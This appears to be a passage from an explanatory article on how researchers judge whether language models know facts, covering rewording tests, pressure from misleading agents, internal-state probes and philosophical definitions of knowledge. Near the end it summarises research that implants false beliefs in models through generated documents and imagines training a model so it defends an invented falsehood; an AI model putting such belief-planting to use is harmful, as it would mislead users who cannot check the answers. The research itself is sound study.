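Tan and colleagues also had a second model read the first model's answer, rather than answer the question itself, and trained a small network on the second model's internal states as it read. For stable errors by Qwen2.5-7B on the science questions, a network using only Qwen's own states had an AUROC of 0.83. Combining it with a network that used Llama-3.1-70B's states raised this to 0.88, and using a second model with only 3 billion parameters raised it to 0.84 or 0.85. The improvement is modest, and the method requires access to the second model's internal states and a set of graded answers for training.

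External text can correct errors that several models share. When Ganesh and colleagues gave models passages retrieved from Wikipedia, the models consistently got more questions right. Some stable errors became unstable instead, because different wordings of a question retrieved different passages. A user who asks twice can notice an unstable error more easily than one that never changes.

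## Do facts labelled known or unknown behave that way in other tests?

When a model answers "Florence" to five wordings of a question and a tester labels the fact as known, the label only summarises those five answers. It becomes more useful if it also predicts other results, such as how easily the model learns the fact in training, whether the model keeps its answer when contradicted, or whether a method for reducing errors can correct a wrong answer.

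### Training a model on facts it didn't know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, graded facts before they trained a model on them. They kept the wording of each question fixed and varied the solved examples that came before it. The model answered by greedy decoding and also by sampling:

| Grade | Greedy answers | Sampled answers |
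|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Right with every set of examples | Not needed for the grade |
| Maybe known | Right with some sets | Not needed for the grade |
| Weakly known | Never right | Right at least once |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right |

The top grade applies the all-wordings rule to example sets instead of wordings. A fact gets the bottom grade only if it fails even the lenient any-wording version of that rule.

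The grades predicted how training would go. The model learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones. Its mistakes about things it had known before rose roughly in line with the number of unknown facts it had learned. Stopping training early limited these mistakes, because by then the model had learned few of the unknown facts.

The study used only one model, from Google's PaLM 2 family, which much stronger models have since replaced. It is therefore better evidence that the grades are meaningful than evidence of how current models learn. Unknown facts are also likely to be rarer and to involve less familiar names, which could by itself slow learning.

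### Errors that another wording corrects

Kim and colleagues applied a similar idea to wrong answers. They took questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA that a model had answered incorrectly and asked each one again in 30 paraphrases. They combined the paraphrases with three instructions, such as a request for a short answer, and five decoding settings, which makes 450 combinations per question. They then sorted the errors into three groups:

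- A "semantic illusion" is an error that at least one combination corrects.
- "Expressed uncertainty" means that no combination produces the right answer, but the model admits doubt at least once.
- A "confabulation" is an error that no combination corrects, and the model never admits doubt.

The first name comes from psychology. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the ark was Noah's.

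The word "confabulation" can cause confusion because two papers, both co-written by Yarin Gal, use it differently. Farquhar and colleagues, who developed semantic entropy, use it for arbitrary wrong answers that change from one sample to the next. Kim and colleagues use it for errors that persist whatever the tester tries. "Corrected" and "uncorrected" errors are clearer names.

Kim and colleagues ran the test on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with and without a further instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know". These are the shares of errors in each group with ten paraphrases:

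| | Uncorrected | Corrected | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No invitation to admit doubt | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| With the invitation | 4% | 64% | 32% |

Adding one instruction moved most of the uncorrected errors into the doubt group. A single admission of doubt was enough to count, so the models may not usually have admitted doubt on those questions. For example, a model that said "I don't know" in one combination and "Rome" in all the others would count as expressing uncertainty.

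The corrected group has the same weakness as the any-wording rule, because one correct answer is enough to put an error in the group. For half of the corrected errors, Gemma was right under at most 17% of the 30 paraphrases (about five), and Llama under at most 13% (about four). A model with a 1% chance of guessing the right answer would have a 99% chance of getting it at least once in 450 independent tries. The tries here are far from independent, but some of the corrected errors are probably lucky guesses.

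Kim and colleagues checked whether the paraphrases contained hints about the answers. They compared the probability of the reference answer after each paraphrase with its probability after the original question. The average difference was close to zero for both corrected and uncorrected errors, so the paraphrases as a group didn't contain hints. The model could still have corrected some errors by lucky guesses.

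### Do the labels settle down?

A label that changes with every extra paraphrase can't predict much. To see how many paraphrases a tester needs, Kim and colleagues drew smaller sets from their 30 and compared the labels with those from the full set. They measured the match with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions that get the same label twice, and $p_e$ is the share that would match if the labels were independent. Kappa reached about 0.8 with ten paraphrases. If the groups had the sizes in the first row of the table above, $p_e$ would be 51%, and a kappa of 0.8 would mean that about 90% of the labels matched.

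The labels were also more stable than the answers. When Llama sampled at a temperature of 0.7, the text of its replies matched across conditions only 34% of the time, while the labels matched 85%. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend about ten paraphrases with greedy or low-temperature decoding as a practical substitute for the full test.

The results for ten and 30 paraphrases match partly because the ten are included in the 30, so an error corrected by any of the ten counts as corrected in both sets. The comparison also can't show how many errors a much larger set would correct. If 1% of all possible wordings would produce the right answer, a random sample of 30 would include none of them 74% of the time, compared with 5% for a sample of 300.

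Kim and colleagues point out that testing more wordings can only shrink the uncorrected group, because an error leaves the group once the model answers any paraphrase correctly, and later wrong answers don't put it back. They conclude that the group's size is an upper limit on how much knowledge is out of reach. This holds under their definition, which counts any right answer as showing access to the fact. If some right answers were lucky guesses, the share of facts the model lacks could exceed that limit.

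### Which errors can other methods fix?

The more demanding test is whether the labels predict the success of methods that had no part in creating them. Kim and colleagues ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting false answers. The methods received only the original question, never the paraphrases or the labels. These are the average results for the methods that rely on estimates of uncertainty:

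| | Uncorrected | Corrected | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed, labels without the invitation | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Errors missed, labels with the invitation | 50% | 36% | 31% |
| Flagged errors put right, labels without the invitation | 4% | 30% | 0% |
| Flagged errors put right, labels with the invitation | 2% | 30% | 0.4% |

The labels clearly predict which errors the methods can correct, but they are less good at predicting which errors the methods detect. Without the invitation to admit doubt, the methods on average missed the two main kinds of error about equally often. With it, they missed on average half of the few errors that stayed uncorrected, though results varied widely between methods, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points.

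Methods that supply outside information fixed about 20% of the uncorrected errors, more than the other methods did, but they still did better on the corrected errors than on the uncorrected ones. If the model lacks a fact, supplying it should usually help, so Kim and colleagues suspect that the added material often didn't contain the missing fact.

The gap between 30% and 4% is partly expected from how the groups were made. In a corrected error, the right answer was already likely enough to appear sometimes. Almost any change to how the model generates answers could produce the right one, even a change unrelated to the fact. The label still helps developers see where a simple fix might work.

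Few researchers check whether an error goes away with a different prompt. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers on hallucination. About 15% passed their first two filters, on definitions and uncertainty, and concluded that a model needed outside knowledge. Most of those, 11% of all the papers, hadn't tried a different prompt.

### Right in 30 samples, wrong under pressure

Researchers can test known facts by trying to make the model abandon them. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu and colleagues started with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 samples. They then preceded each question with a made-up conversation in which other AI agents all gave the same plausible wrong answer. The model's accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

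Perfect agreement across samples therefore didn't predict that the model would stand by its answer. Xu and colleagues argue that a model holds a fact more firmly if it also knows related facts, and they propose a score based on these neighbours. For a target question with $m$ neighbouring questions, the score is:

$$S=\hat p_0\times\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\hat p_i\right)^{1/m}$$

$\hat p_0$ is the share of right answers to the target question, and $\hat p_i$ is the share for the $i$-th neighbour. The second factor is a geometric mean, which falls sharply if the model does badly on even one neighbour. Suppose a model always correctly says Dante was born in Florence, and gets four neighbouring questions right 100%, 100%, 90% and 40% of the time. The score is $0.36^{1/4}$, or about 0.77. If the model always got the last question wrong, the score would be zero.

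DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the neighbouring questions, and three experts reviewed them. Each fact has nearly eight on average, all yes-or-no or multiple choice. In one example, the tested model correctly and consistently named Belfast as the city in Waldo County, Maine, where a railway line began. But when asked whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it answered no. When given a text that placed Burnham Junction, another town on the line, in the county, it changed its original answer to Burnham Junction.

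For the main experiment, Xu and colleagues took facts that each of four models had answered with perfect consistency, and compared the 35% with the highest scores and the 35% with the lowest. Some of the misleading texts stated the wrong answer. Others only gave true information about it, to bring it to the model's attention. Each text came either from supposed fellow agents or from a source such as a blog or an academic paper. The table shows accuracy after a single piece of misleading text:

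| Model | Agents: low score | Agents: high score | Sources: low score | Sources: high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.0% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 70.8% | 82.4% | 75.2% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 77.3% | 88.1% | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 71.4% | 81.3% | 80.3% | 88.2% |

The high-scoring facts did better every time, by about 8 to 12 points. The difference is modest, since most answers in the low group survived too. Using the group alone to predict which of Qwen3-30B's answers would fail in front of other agents would give an AUROC of about 0.58. That calculation leaves out the middle 30% of facts, which are probably harder to tell apart.

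The difference grew as more agents gave a false answer. When none did, Qwen3-30B's accuracy was 97% on low-scoring facts and 98% on high-scoring ones. When all six did, it was 62% and 81%. Even these lower accuracies are far above the 33.8% in the first test, which used the same model and also a unanimous false answer. The 33.8% figure therefore seems to depend heavily on how the conversation is set up.

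The score may partly measure how famous a fact is. Another language model rated each fact's popularity from 1 to 10, and the median was about 7 for high-scoring facts and about 4 for low-scoring ones. The high-scoring facts were also easier. Xu and colleagues report these differences but don't compare facts of equal popularity, so it isn't clear how much the neighbours add beyond popularity.

Most of the neighbouring questions also concern the answer rather than its link to the subject. To check the answer "Florence", a tester would ask whether Florence is in Tuscany. A model that names Florence for every medieval Italian poet could still answer correctly, using other facts about the city. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the original answer wasn't just a favourite guess.

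### Does giving way show that the model didn't know?

A model that abandons a right answer in front of others may still know it and be deferring to them. Xu and colleagues designed their test with the psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments in mind. Asch's participants often agreed with a group that gave a plainly wrong answer about the length of a line, even though they could see the right one.

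A model can have good reason to change its answer when other agents disagree. Suppose it assigns a 99% probability to Florence, and assumes that each of the other agents is right 80% of the time and would wrongly say "Rome" 2% of the time. If one agent says Rome, the odds in favour of Florence fall from 99 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1. If a second independent agent says Rome, the odds become about 16 to 1 against Florence. It might be reasonable to doubt that the agents are independent, since they may all have been trained on the same text. But the calculation shows that a model can change its answer despite having stored the right one.

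Some of the results support this reply. When Xu and colleagues asked Qwen3-30B to reconsider, its loss of accuracy on low-scoring facts fell from 28.8% to 16.0%, although it received no new information about the question. The conversation also doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model that gave Florence 30 times in a row will presumably give it again if the tester starts over without the false answers.

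Deference doesn't explain every case, however. One model always named Queen Emma as a co-founder of a hospital in Hawaii. After it read an exchange in which another participant correctly confirmed that Queen Victoria reigned over the United Kingdom, it named Victoria as the co-founder. The model may have taken the remark as a hint, but it wasn't deferring to anyone's opinion, because nobody had claimed that Victoria had anything to do with the hospital.

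Testers should therefore be careful when using pressure to find out what a model has stored. Keeping an answer under pressure is some evidence that the model holds the fact firmly, but changing it is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't know the fact, especially if someone in the conversation stated the wrong answer outright.

### Adding a sentence that has nothing to do with the answer

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, avoid the problem of deference by changing the context without suggesting an answer. They put one sentence on the same general topic before the question, without changing the question's wording. For example, they put "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019.

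For each question, they collected 30 answers without an added sentence and 30 with various added sentences. They then measured how far the distribution of answers had moved:

$$C3=1-\tilde D\left(P_{\text{original}},P_{\text{changed}}\right)$$

$\tilde D$ is the distance between the two distributions, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If a model answers "Florence" 30 times without the added sentences and splits evenly between Florence and Rome with them, the score drops. If it splits evenly both times, the true distance is zero and the score should be high, even though the model is unsure. But two sets of 30 varied answers rarely match exactly, which may still lower the score for unsure models.

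The researchers tested whether the score predicted right answers. These are the AUROC values, averaged over 16 models:

| Test | Added sentences | Repeated samples | Rewordings | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| FActScore (facts in longer texts) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
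| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| MMLU (school statistics) | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Added sentences did best on all six tests, although their lead over repeated samples was small on most. On SimpleQA, their score was also much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.17 compared with 0.39 for repeated samples. Stability in a neutral context therefore predicts whether an answer is right, even though correctness isn't used to calculate it.

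On every test, agreement across rewordings predicted right answers slightly less well than agreement across repeated samples. Wu and colleagues blame the software that wrote the rewordings, which can change a question's meaning. If that is the reason, carefully checked rewordings might do better. The comparison also treats each method separately, so it doesn't show whether rewordings could improve a prediction that already uses repeated samples.

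Wu and colleagues also combined the score with accuracy to sort questions into four groups, averaging over the 16 models:

- "Mastered" questions have high accuracy and stable answers.
- "Brittle" questions have high accuracy, but the answers shift when the context changes.
- "Biased" questions have low accuracy and stable answers, so they include stable errors.
- "Unlearned" questions have low accuracy and unstable answers.

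SimpleQA consists mostly of unlearned questions, and the school statistics test has a noticeable cluster of biased ones. The boundaries between groups are the median accuracy and median stability over all six tests, so adding an easier test can move a question from "mastered" to "brittle" even if no answer to it changes. Wu and colleagues suggest that brittle questions may have leaked into the models' training text, but low stability alone can't show that. The biased questions show that stability in changing contexts, like agreement across rewordings, can't distinguish a known fact from a consistent error.

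### Facts added by later training

Researchers can also create known facts. Xu and colleagues chose 100 facts that Qwen2.5-32B had failed to answer correctly and taught them to the model in three ways. The first used thousands of paraphrased questions and answers, and the second used questions based on supporting evidence. The third started from the result of the first and trained the model to give the same answer whatever text came before the question. The stress tests then used the same kinds of pressure as before:

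| Training | Accuracy without pressure | With misleading agents | With misleading sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 8.2% | 4.6% |
| Paraphrased questions | 92.4% | 20.1% | 41.6% |
| Supporting evidence | 85.4% | 31.0% | 35.7% |
| Same answer in varied contexts | 93.0% | 58.1% | 63.0% |

After training on paraphrases, the model looked as if it knew the facts, but it lost most of the right answers under pressure. It kept far more of its right answers on facts from its original training, with 74% to 84% surviving misleading agents in the main experiment. The two sets of facts aren't matched, because the older ones had all passed a test of perfect consistency. Still, this is fairly good evidence that training on many wordings can produce right answers that the model easily abandons.

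The third method gave much better results, but its training resembled the test, because both put text before a question and rewarded the model for ignoring that text. The third method also used 30,000 examples, three times as many as each of the other methods. A fair test of whether the model had learned the facts more deeply would use a task it hadn't practised in training, such as answering reverse questions.

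None of the three methods obviously harmed performance on other tests. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 73% to between 80% and 83%, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics stayed between 89% and 92%. These results are consistent with the 2024 finding that learning unknown facts makes a model less reliable about others, because neither test measures recall of the short, specific facts on which that damage appeared. With only 100 new facts, any such damage might also have been too small to notice.

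In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used several methods to make models accept false facts, then tested how deeply the models had accepted them. They checked whether a model applied the falsehood to related problems, including estimates several logical steps away, and whether it stuck to the falsehood when challenged or told to examine its own answer. They also checked whether the falsehood looked like a genuine fact in the model's internal states.

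Prompting and direct edits to the parameters produced only shallow acceptance of a falsehood. Training on generated documents that treated the falsehood as true often led the model to handle it much like its genuine knowledge. But claims that contradicted basic facts about the world remained fragile and looked different from genuine knowledge inside the model.

This result limits what we can learn from any test of how firmly a model holds a claim. Suppose someone trains a model on hundreds of invented articles that mention Dante's birth in Rome. That claim doesn't contradict anything basic, so it could be one of the falsehoods that a model learns to assert consistently. The model might then answer "Rome" under every wording, give matching answers to related questions and defend the claim when challenged. A tester without a reference answer would have no reason to doubt it.

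### Right answers that a model ranks first but never gives

The opposite mistake is to label a fact as unknown when the model has stored it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such facts by asking how well a model ranks possible answers, whatever answer it actually gives. For a question $q$, they pair every right answer $a$ with every plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$ and count the share of pairs in which the right one scores higher:

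$$K_q=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

$\Omega$ is the set of pairs and $S$ is the score the model gives an answer. The model's knowledge of a fact is the average of $K_q$ over all paraphrases of the question. The model knows the fact perfectly if this average is 1, which requires every right answer to score higher than every wrong one under every wording.

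The result depends on which score the tester uses. An external score relies on token probabilities, including the probability that the model calls an answer true. An internal score can also use the model's intermediate calculations. In this invented example, the two disagree about Dante:

| Answer | Token probability | Internal score |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | 40% | 0.35 |
| Florence | 25% | 0.80 |
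| Naples | 20% | 0.30 |
| Milan | 15% | 0.10 |

Florence ranks above two of the three wrong answers by token probability, so $K_q$ is 67%, and above all three by the internal score, which raises $K_q$ to 100%. Greedy decoding would produce "Rome". Gekhman and colleagues call this difference hidden knowledge, provided that the internal score outperforms every external one by a clear margin over a whole set of facts.

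Gekhman and colleagues tested versions of Llama (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Gemma (9 billion). They used about 1,700 questions on four types of fact: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. Each model answered every question 1,000 times by sampling and once by greedy decoding, and another language model compared these answers with the reference answer. For the internal score, the researchers trained a linear classifier on other questions to predict from the model's internal states whether an answer was right.

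The internal score measured more knowledge than any external score in all three models, by 40% on average. This gap is relative, so an external score of 50% would correspond to an internal score of 70%. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma, so a tester can't apply a standard correction to the number of facts that a model appears to know.

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. Gekhman and colleagues then added the reference answer to the sampled answers. In about one in six of these questions, or 9% of all questions, the internal score ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer, although the model had not produced it in any sample. Any rule based on those samples, including the any-wording rule, would count these facts as unknown.

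The classifier's training leaves some room for doubt. The classifier never saw the test questions, but it could have learned general signs of a plausible answer, such as which record labels suit a certain kind of music. The researchers chose types of fact that are hard to guess, though a product's name sometimes gives away its manufacturer. An answer from a database might also differ from the model's own answers in ways unrelated to whether the model knows the fact.

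Ranking a list of answers is also easier than producing one, just as multiple choice is easier than an open question. A fact that the model never states is of little help to a user, even if the model's internal states contain it.

When Gekhman and colleagues chose the sampled answer with the highest internal score, they got 12% more right answers, in relative terms, than with greedy decoding. They estimate a further 40% gain if the models also produced the right answers that the internal score would rank first. Sampling can't deliver that gain because it hardly ever produces those answers. Thinking might recover some of them, as it did for many of the facts that models in the WikiProfile test had encoded but couldn't recall. However, the two studies used different models and different signs that a fact was stored.

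## Should agreement define knowledge or only count as evidence for it?

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues found correct answers that a model's internal score ranked first but that the model never produced in 1,000 samples. Whether the model knew those answers depends on how we define knowledge, so drawing more samples can't settle the question.

Agreement across rewordings could be part of what knowing a fact is, so that a model whose answers change with the wording doesn't know the fact, by definition. Or it could be only a sign of knowing, which usually accompanies knowledge but can occur without it. Fever, for example, is a sign of malaria but can have other causes, whereas infection with the parasite is what malaria is.

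The main reason to include agreement in the definition of knowledge is that a fact is distinct from any one sentence that states it. Suppose a tourist says "Florence" when a guide asks where Dante was born, and "Rome" a minute later when the guide asks for Dante's birthplace. If the tourist understood both questions, the guide would probably conclude that the tourist had learned a phrase but not the fact.

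The main reason to treat agreement only as evidence of knowledge is that either can occur without the other. If a model gives the same favourite guess every time a question about Dante is reworded, its answers agree perfectly even if it knows nothing about him. And if a model answers ten rewordings correctly but gets an eleventh wrong, it hasn't forgotten the fact in between.

A defender of the definition can reply that it covers all reasonable wordings, including untested ones. On this view, a model that gives the same answer to ten rewordings but a different one to the eleventh never knew the fact. But no tester can try every wording, so even people who accept the definition have to treat agreement across ten as only evidence of agreement across the rest.

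### Five definitions of knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* reports that no analysis has won wide acceptance, so philosophy has no standard definition that could settle the question. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five well-known definitions to language models.

They first define two kinds of belief. A model believes a statement $p$ if it gives $p$ high confidence compared with the alternatives, such as other birthplaces. It "believes+" $p$ if it also believes everything that follows from $p$ and believes nothing that contradicts $p$. The last column below shows what each definition implies for rewordings.

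| Definition and philosopher | The model knows $p$ if | What this requires of rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| tb-knowledge (Sartwell) | $p$ is true and the model believes+ it | A right answer under every wording |
| j-knowledge (Nozick) | $p$ is true, the model believes it, and the belief is partly interpretable, which serves as its justification | Nothing directly |
| g-knowledge (Williamson) | $p$ is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Nothing directly |
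| v-knowledge (Zagzebski) | $p$ is true, the model believes it, and only truthfulness motivates the belief | No fixed number of right answers, but guesses don't count |
| p-knowledge (Austin) | The model probably tb-knows $p$ and relevant statements that follow from it | Right answers to most rewordings and most related questions |

Only tb-knowledge makes agreement under every wording part of the definition. A model that believes+ a statement must believe everything that follows from it, including every rewording, since a rewording means the same thing. But every truth of logic also follows from any statement, so a model would have to believe all of them to know where Dante was born. Read literally, the definition implies that no person or model knows anything.

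The looser p-knowledge is closer to what a tester could check. Fierro and colleagues illustrate it with the footballer Lionel Messi. If someone edits a model to name a new team for him, its answers about his league and country of residence should also change. They note that "relevant" could mean relevant to the fact or to some task, such as classifying legal texts, so a tester has to choose.

For j-knowledge, they suggest that a justification might be the training texts behind an answer, a written chain of reasoning, a citation, or a well-calibrated probability, none of which involves asking the question twice. For v-knowledge, they point to research that discards a fact if the model can predict it without a crucial part of the question. This resembles the control that removes Dante's name to see whether the model still answers "Florence".

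The formal version of g-knowledge doesn't require $p$ to be true. On its loosest reading, which Fierro and colleagues call extreme, a model knows whatever it outputs, so a model that answered "Florence" under one wording and "Rome" under another would know both. Williamson himself, by contrast, holds that people can know only what is true, and that knowledge can't be broken down into simpler parts such as belief and justification.

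Fierro and colleagues report that some earlier studies of language models require correct predictions across paraphrases (De Cao et al., 2021; Zhong et al., 2023), and that others also require correct predictions about facts that follow logically (Kassner et al., 2021; Cohen et al., 2024). Most other studies follow LAMA, which requires only one successful wording. Fierro and colleagues also found that studies that edit facts in a model typically test knowledge more strictly after the edit than before it. These studies use one right answer to decide what the model knew before the edit, but use paraphrases to judge whether the edit worked.

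Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of whom considered themselves philosophers and 36% computer scientists. The respondents rated how far they agreed with each definition, and the two groups preferred different ones. They also disagreed about when a language model knows something, apparently because they had slightly different definitions in mind. With only about 38 computer scientists, any percentage near 50% for that group has a margin of error of roughly 16 points. The survey is therefore better evidence that researchers use "know" differently than that any one definition is the most popular. Readers will interpret a paper's claims about what a model "knows" differently unless the paper defines the word.

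Other accounts start from what a model can do. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim grant language models "instrumental knowledge", meaning success at generating the next token in particular kinds of task. If completing a sentence and answering a question are different tasks, a model could have this knowledge in one and lack it in the other, so knowledge wouldn't require agreement across formats. Critics object that "instrumental knowledge" normally means what people and other animals learn from the results of their own actions, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. They argue that even a robust ability to guess what comes next isn't knowledge of that kind.

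### Nozick's conditions

Fierro and colleagues describe Nozick's definition as justified true belief, and write that the philosopher Edmund Gettier challenged it in 1963. But Nozick first published his account in 1981, and he designed it partly to handle Gettier's cases. In an abridged version of that text, Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, replaces justification with two conditions about what would happen if things were different. A person knows a fact if:

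1. The fact is true.
2. The person believes it.
3. If it weren't true, the person wouldn't believe it.
4. If it were true, the person would believe it.

Philosophers call Nozick's third condition sensitivity and his fourth adherence. Adherence requires more than that the fact is true and the person believes it. The person would also have to believe it in slightly different circumstances where it was still true.

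Asking a question in other words tests something like adherence. Dante's birthplace stays the same and only the circumstances of the question change, so the tester sees whether the model would still answer "Florence". Because rewording never changes where Dante was born, it can't show what the model would answer if he had been born somewhere else. The second and third columns below therefore stay hidden from a tester who has only the answers:

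| Case | Is the answer true? | Would the model drop the answer if it were false? | Same answer under other wordings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Florence", learned from texts about Dante | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Florence", the favourite guess for any medieval Italian poet | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Rome", a stable error | No | No | Yes |
| "Florence", learned but available under one wording only | Yes | Yes, under that wording | No |

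A test of agreement can't distinguish the first three cases. Checking against a reference answer identifies the stable error, but it can't distinguish a learned fact from a favourite answer that happens to be correct.

An experimenter could test sensitivity directly by training two copies of a small model on texts that differ only in Dante's stated birthplace. If the copy trained on the altered text still answered "Florence", the answer wouldn't depend on the fact. Facts that have changed, such as the name of Kazakhstan's capital, allow an easier test, because a tester could compare models trained on text from before and after the change. If each model gives the name that was right at the time, training has made the answer change with the fact.

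A model's training doesn't cover later changes, however, so whether the model knows the present name depends partly on how easily the name could have changed since then. The same is true of someone who has spent the year on an expedition without news.

Nozick's examples also help interpret the experiments in which models gave up right answers. In a case he takes from Gilbert Harman, newspapers truthfully report that a dictator has been killed, then all falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and still believes the original report. Nozick says this person doesn't know that the dictator was killed, because he would have believed the denials if he had heard them.

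A model that answers "Florence" 30 times and switches to "Rome" when other agents say so is in a similar position to the person in Harman's story. But that person could easily have heard the denials, because they are everywhere, while most users' questions are unlikely to include a unanimous group of lying agents. If only fairly likely circumstances count, the switch to "Rome" doesn't show that the model lacked the knowledge.

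Baumann (2008) notes in *Is Knowledge Safe?* that Nozick's conditions cover only situations close to the actual one. The same restriction applies to rewordings. "What is Dante's birthplace?" is a small change from "Where was Dante born?", while a question with a double negative and archaic vocabulary is a large one. Adherence would therefore require right answers only to the questions people are likely to ask. The all-wordings rule is stricter when a program has searched for the hardest rewordings.

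Nozick's account also covers only situations in which the person forms the belief by the same method. If a model's method is "respond to this exact sentence", a different wording involves a different method, so the answer has no bearing on adherence. If the method is "use what training stored about Dante", every wording tests adherence. People who disagree about whether rewording tests knowledge may be disagreeing about how to describe the method.

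Another of Nozick's examples bears on facts added by later training. Scientists stimulate the brain of a man floating in a tank and make him believe, correctly, that he is floating in a tank. He wouldn't believe it if he weren't in the tank, so he meets the third condition. But the scientists could as easily have given him the opposite belief, so he fails the fourth. Similarly, developers who train a model to say that Dante was born in Florence could have trained it to say Rome. But developers usually pick a fact because a reliable source supports it, so the model's answer depends on the truth through them, as a pupil's does through a teacher. Two models could therefore give the same answers to every rewording while only one knew the fact, because the other's developers had picked its facts at random.

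### Safety

Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard have defended another condition, safety. In Sosa's simple form, a belief is safe if the person would hold it only if it were true. Adherence is the converse condition, that the person would hold the belief if it were true.

Adherence is easy to confuse with safety. *Fact-Tracking Belief and the Backward Clock* (2018) first defines adherence as Nozick does, but then describes safety when explaining it, saying that if the person held the belief in slightly changed circumstances, the belief would still be true.

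Sosa's simple form says little about a settled historical fact. Dante's birthplace is the same in all nearby situations, so anyone who believes the truth about it holds a safe belief, even by luck. Other versions, including Pritchard's, therefore ask whether the same method could easily have produced any false belief, including one about something else. This can separate cases that agreement treats alike:

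| Answers to 20 wordings | Adherence | Safety of the method |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Florence, learned from texts about Dante | Holds | Holds |
| 12 Florence, 8 "I don't know" | Fails | Holds |
| 12 Florence, 8 Rome | Fails | Fails |
| 20 Florence, the favourite guess for medieval Italian poets | Holds | Fails, because the same guess is false for Petrarch, who was born in Arezzo |

The second row matters because some philosophers, including Sosa and Saul Kripke, have argued against making adherence a condition of knowledge. A smoke alarm that misses half of all fires but never sounds without one still lets people know there is a fire when it sounds. Similarly, a model that gives either the correct answer or "I don't know" could have knowledge when it gives the correct answer. But if a tester counts "I don't know" as wrong, the all-wordings rule gives this model the same result as one that answers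 "Rome" eight times.

The method in the last row fails only if it includes guessing about Petrarch. If the method is "answer questions about Dante", it never produces a false answer. Philosophers have no agreed way to decide how broadly to describe a method, so the result depends partly on the tester's choice. In practice, a tester can ask about several similar poets and report how often the model gives each of them the same birthplace.

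### Knowing a fact without being sure of it

*Knowing That P Without Believing that P* retells Colin Radford's 1966 story of Jean, a student who is certain that he knows no English history. When someone asks him for dates such as the death of Queen Elizabeth I, he gets many right, although he feels that he is guessing. Surprised, he concludes that he knows some history after all. Radford held that Jean knew Elizabeth died in 1603 without believing it.

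If Radford is right, a model could know a fact while giving it a low probability, and definitions that require high confidence would be wrong. But the story doesn't involve different wordings, and Jean might give 1603 however anyone phrased the question. Jean is persuaded by the number of dates he gets right. If each guess had a one-in-100 chance, he would get five in a row by luck once in ten billion attempts. This evidence comes from several facts and doesn't depend on agreement across rewordings, but agreement could still be a condition of knowledge.

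A case from Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010) comes closer. Ben reads an email saying that a bridge on his route to work is closed, then absent-mindedly drives towards it anyway. He would presumably give the right answer if a colleague asked about the bridge, but his driving doesn't reflect what he read. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel find it natural to say that someone like Ben knows the bridge is closed without fully believing it. If so, a person can use what they know in one situation and fail to in another, much as a model might use a stored fact to answer one wording of a question but not another.

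The usual reply to Radford is that Jean isn't a clear case of knowledge. Rose and Schaffer (2013), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, instead argue that the unsure student does believe the answer, because he is disposed to give it even if he doesn't feel convinced. When they asked people about belief in this sense, the replies fitted the view that knowledge requires belief.

*God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013), by contrast, presents four new studies and argues that philosophers shouldn't take that view for granted. In *Problematizing B Condition on Knowledge* (2013), Schwitzgebel thinks that even the critical studies add to an emerging consensus that the belief condition is a problem, though he doesn't expect the consensus to last. All this research shows how people use the words "know" and "believe", so it may not settle what a language model has to do to know a fact.

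Gilbert Ryle's 1949 distinction between capacities and tendencies helps explain why both sides seem partly right. An online discussion of *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* quotes his view that "know" is a capacity verb and "believe" a tendency verb. Someone can have a capacity and rarely use it. A sprinter who can run 100 metres in ten seconds has that ability even if she mostly walks. On this view, the any-wording rule looks for a capacity, while agreement measures a tendency. But one right answer that could be a guess doesn't prove that the model has the capacity, just as one fast time from a faulty stopwatch wouldn't prove the sprinter's ability.

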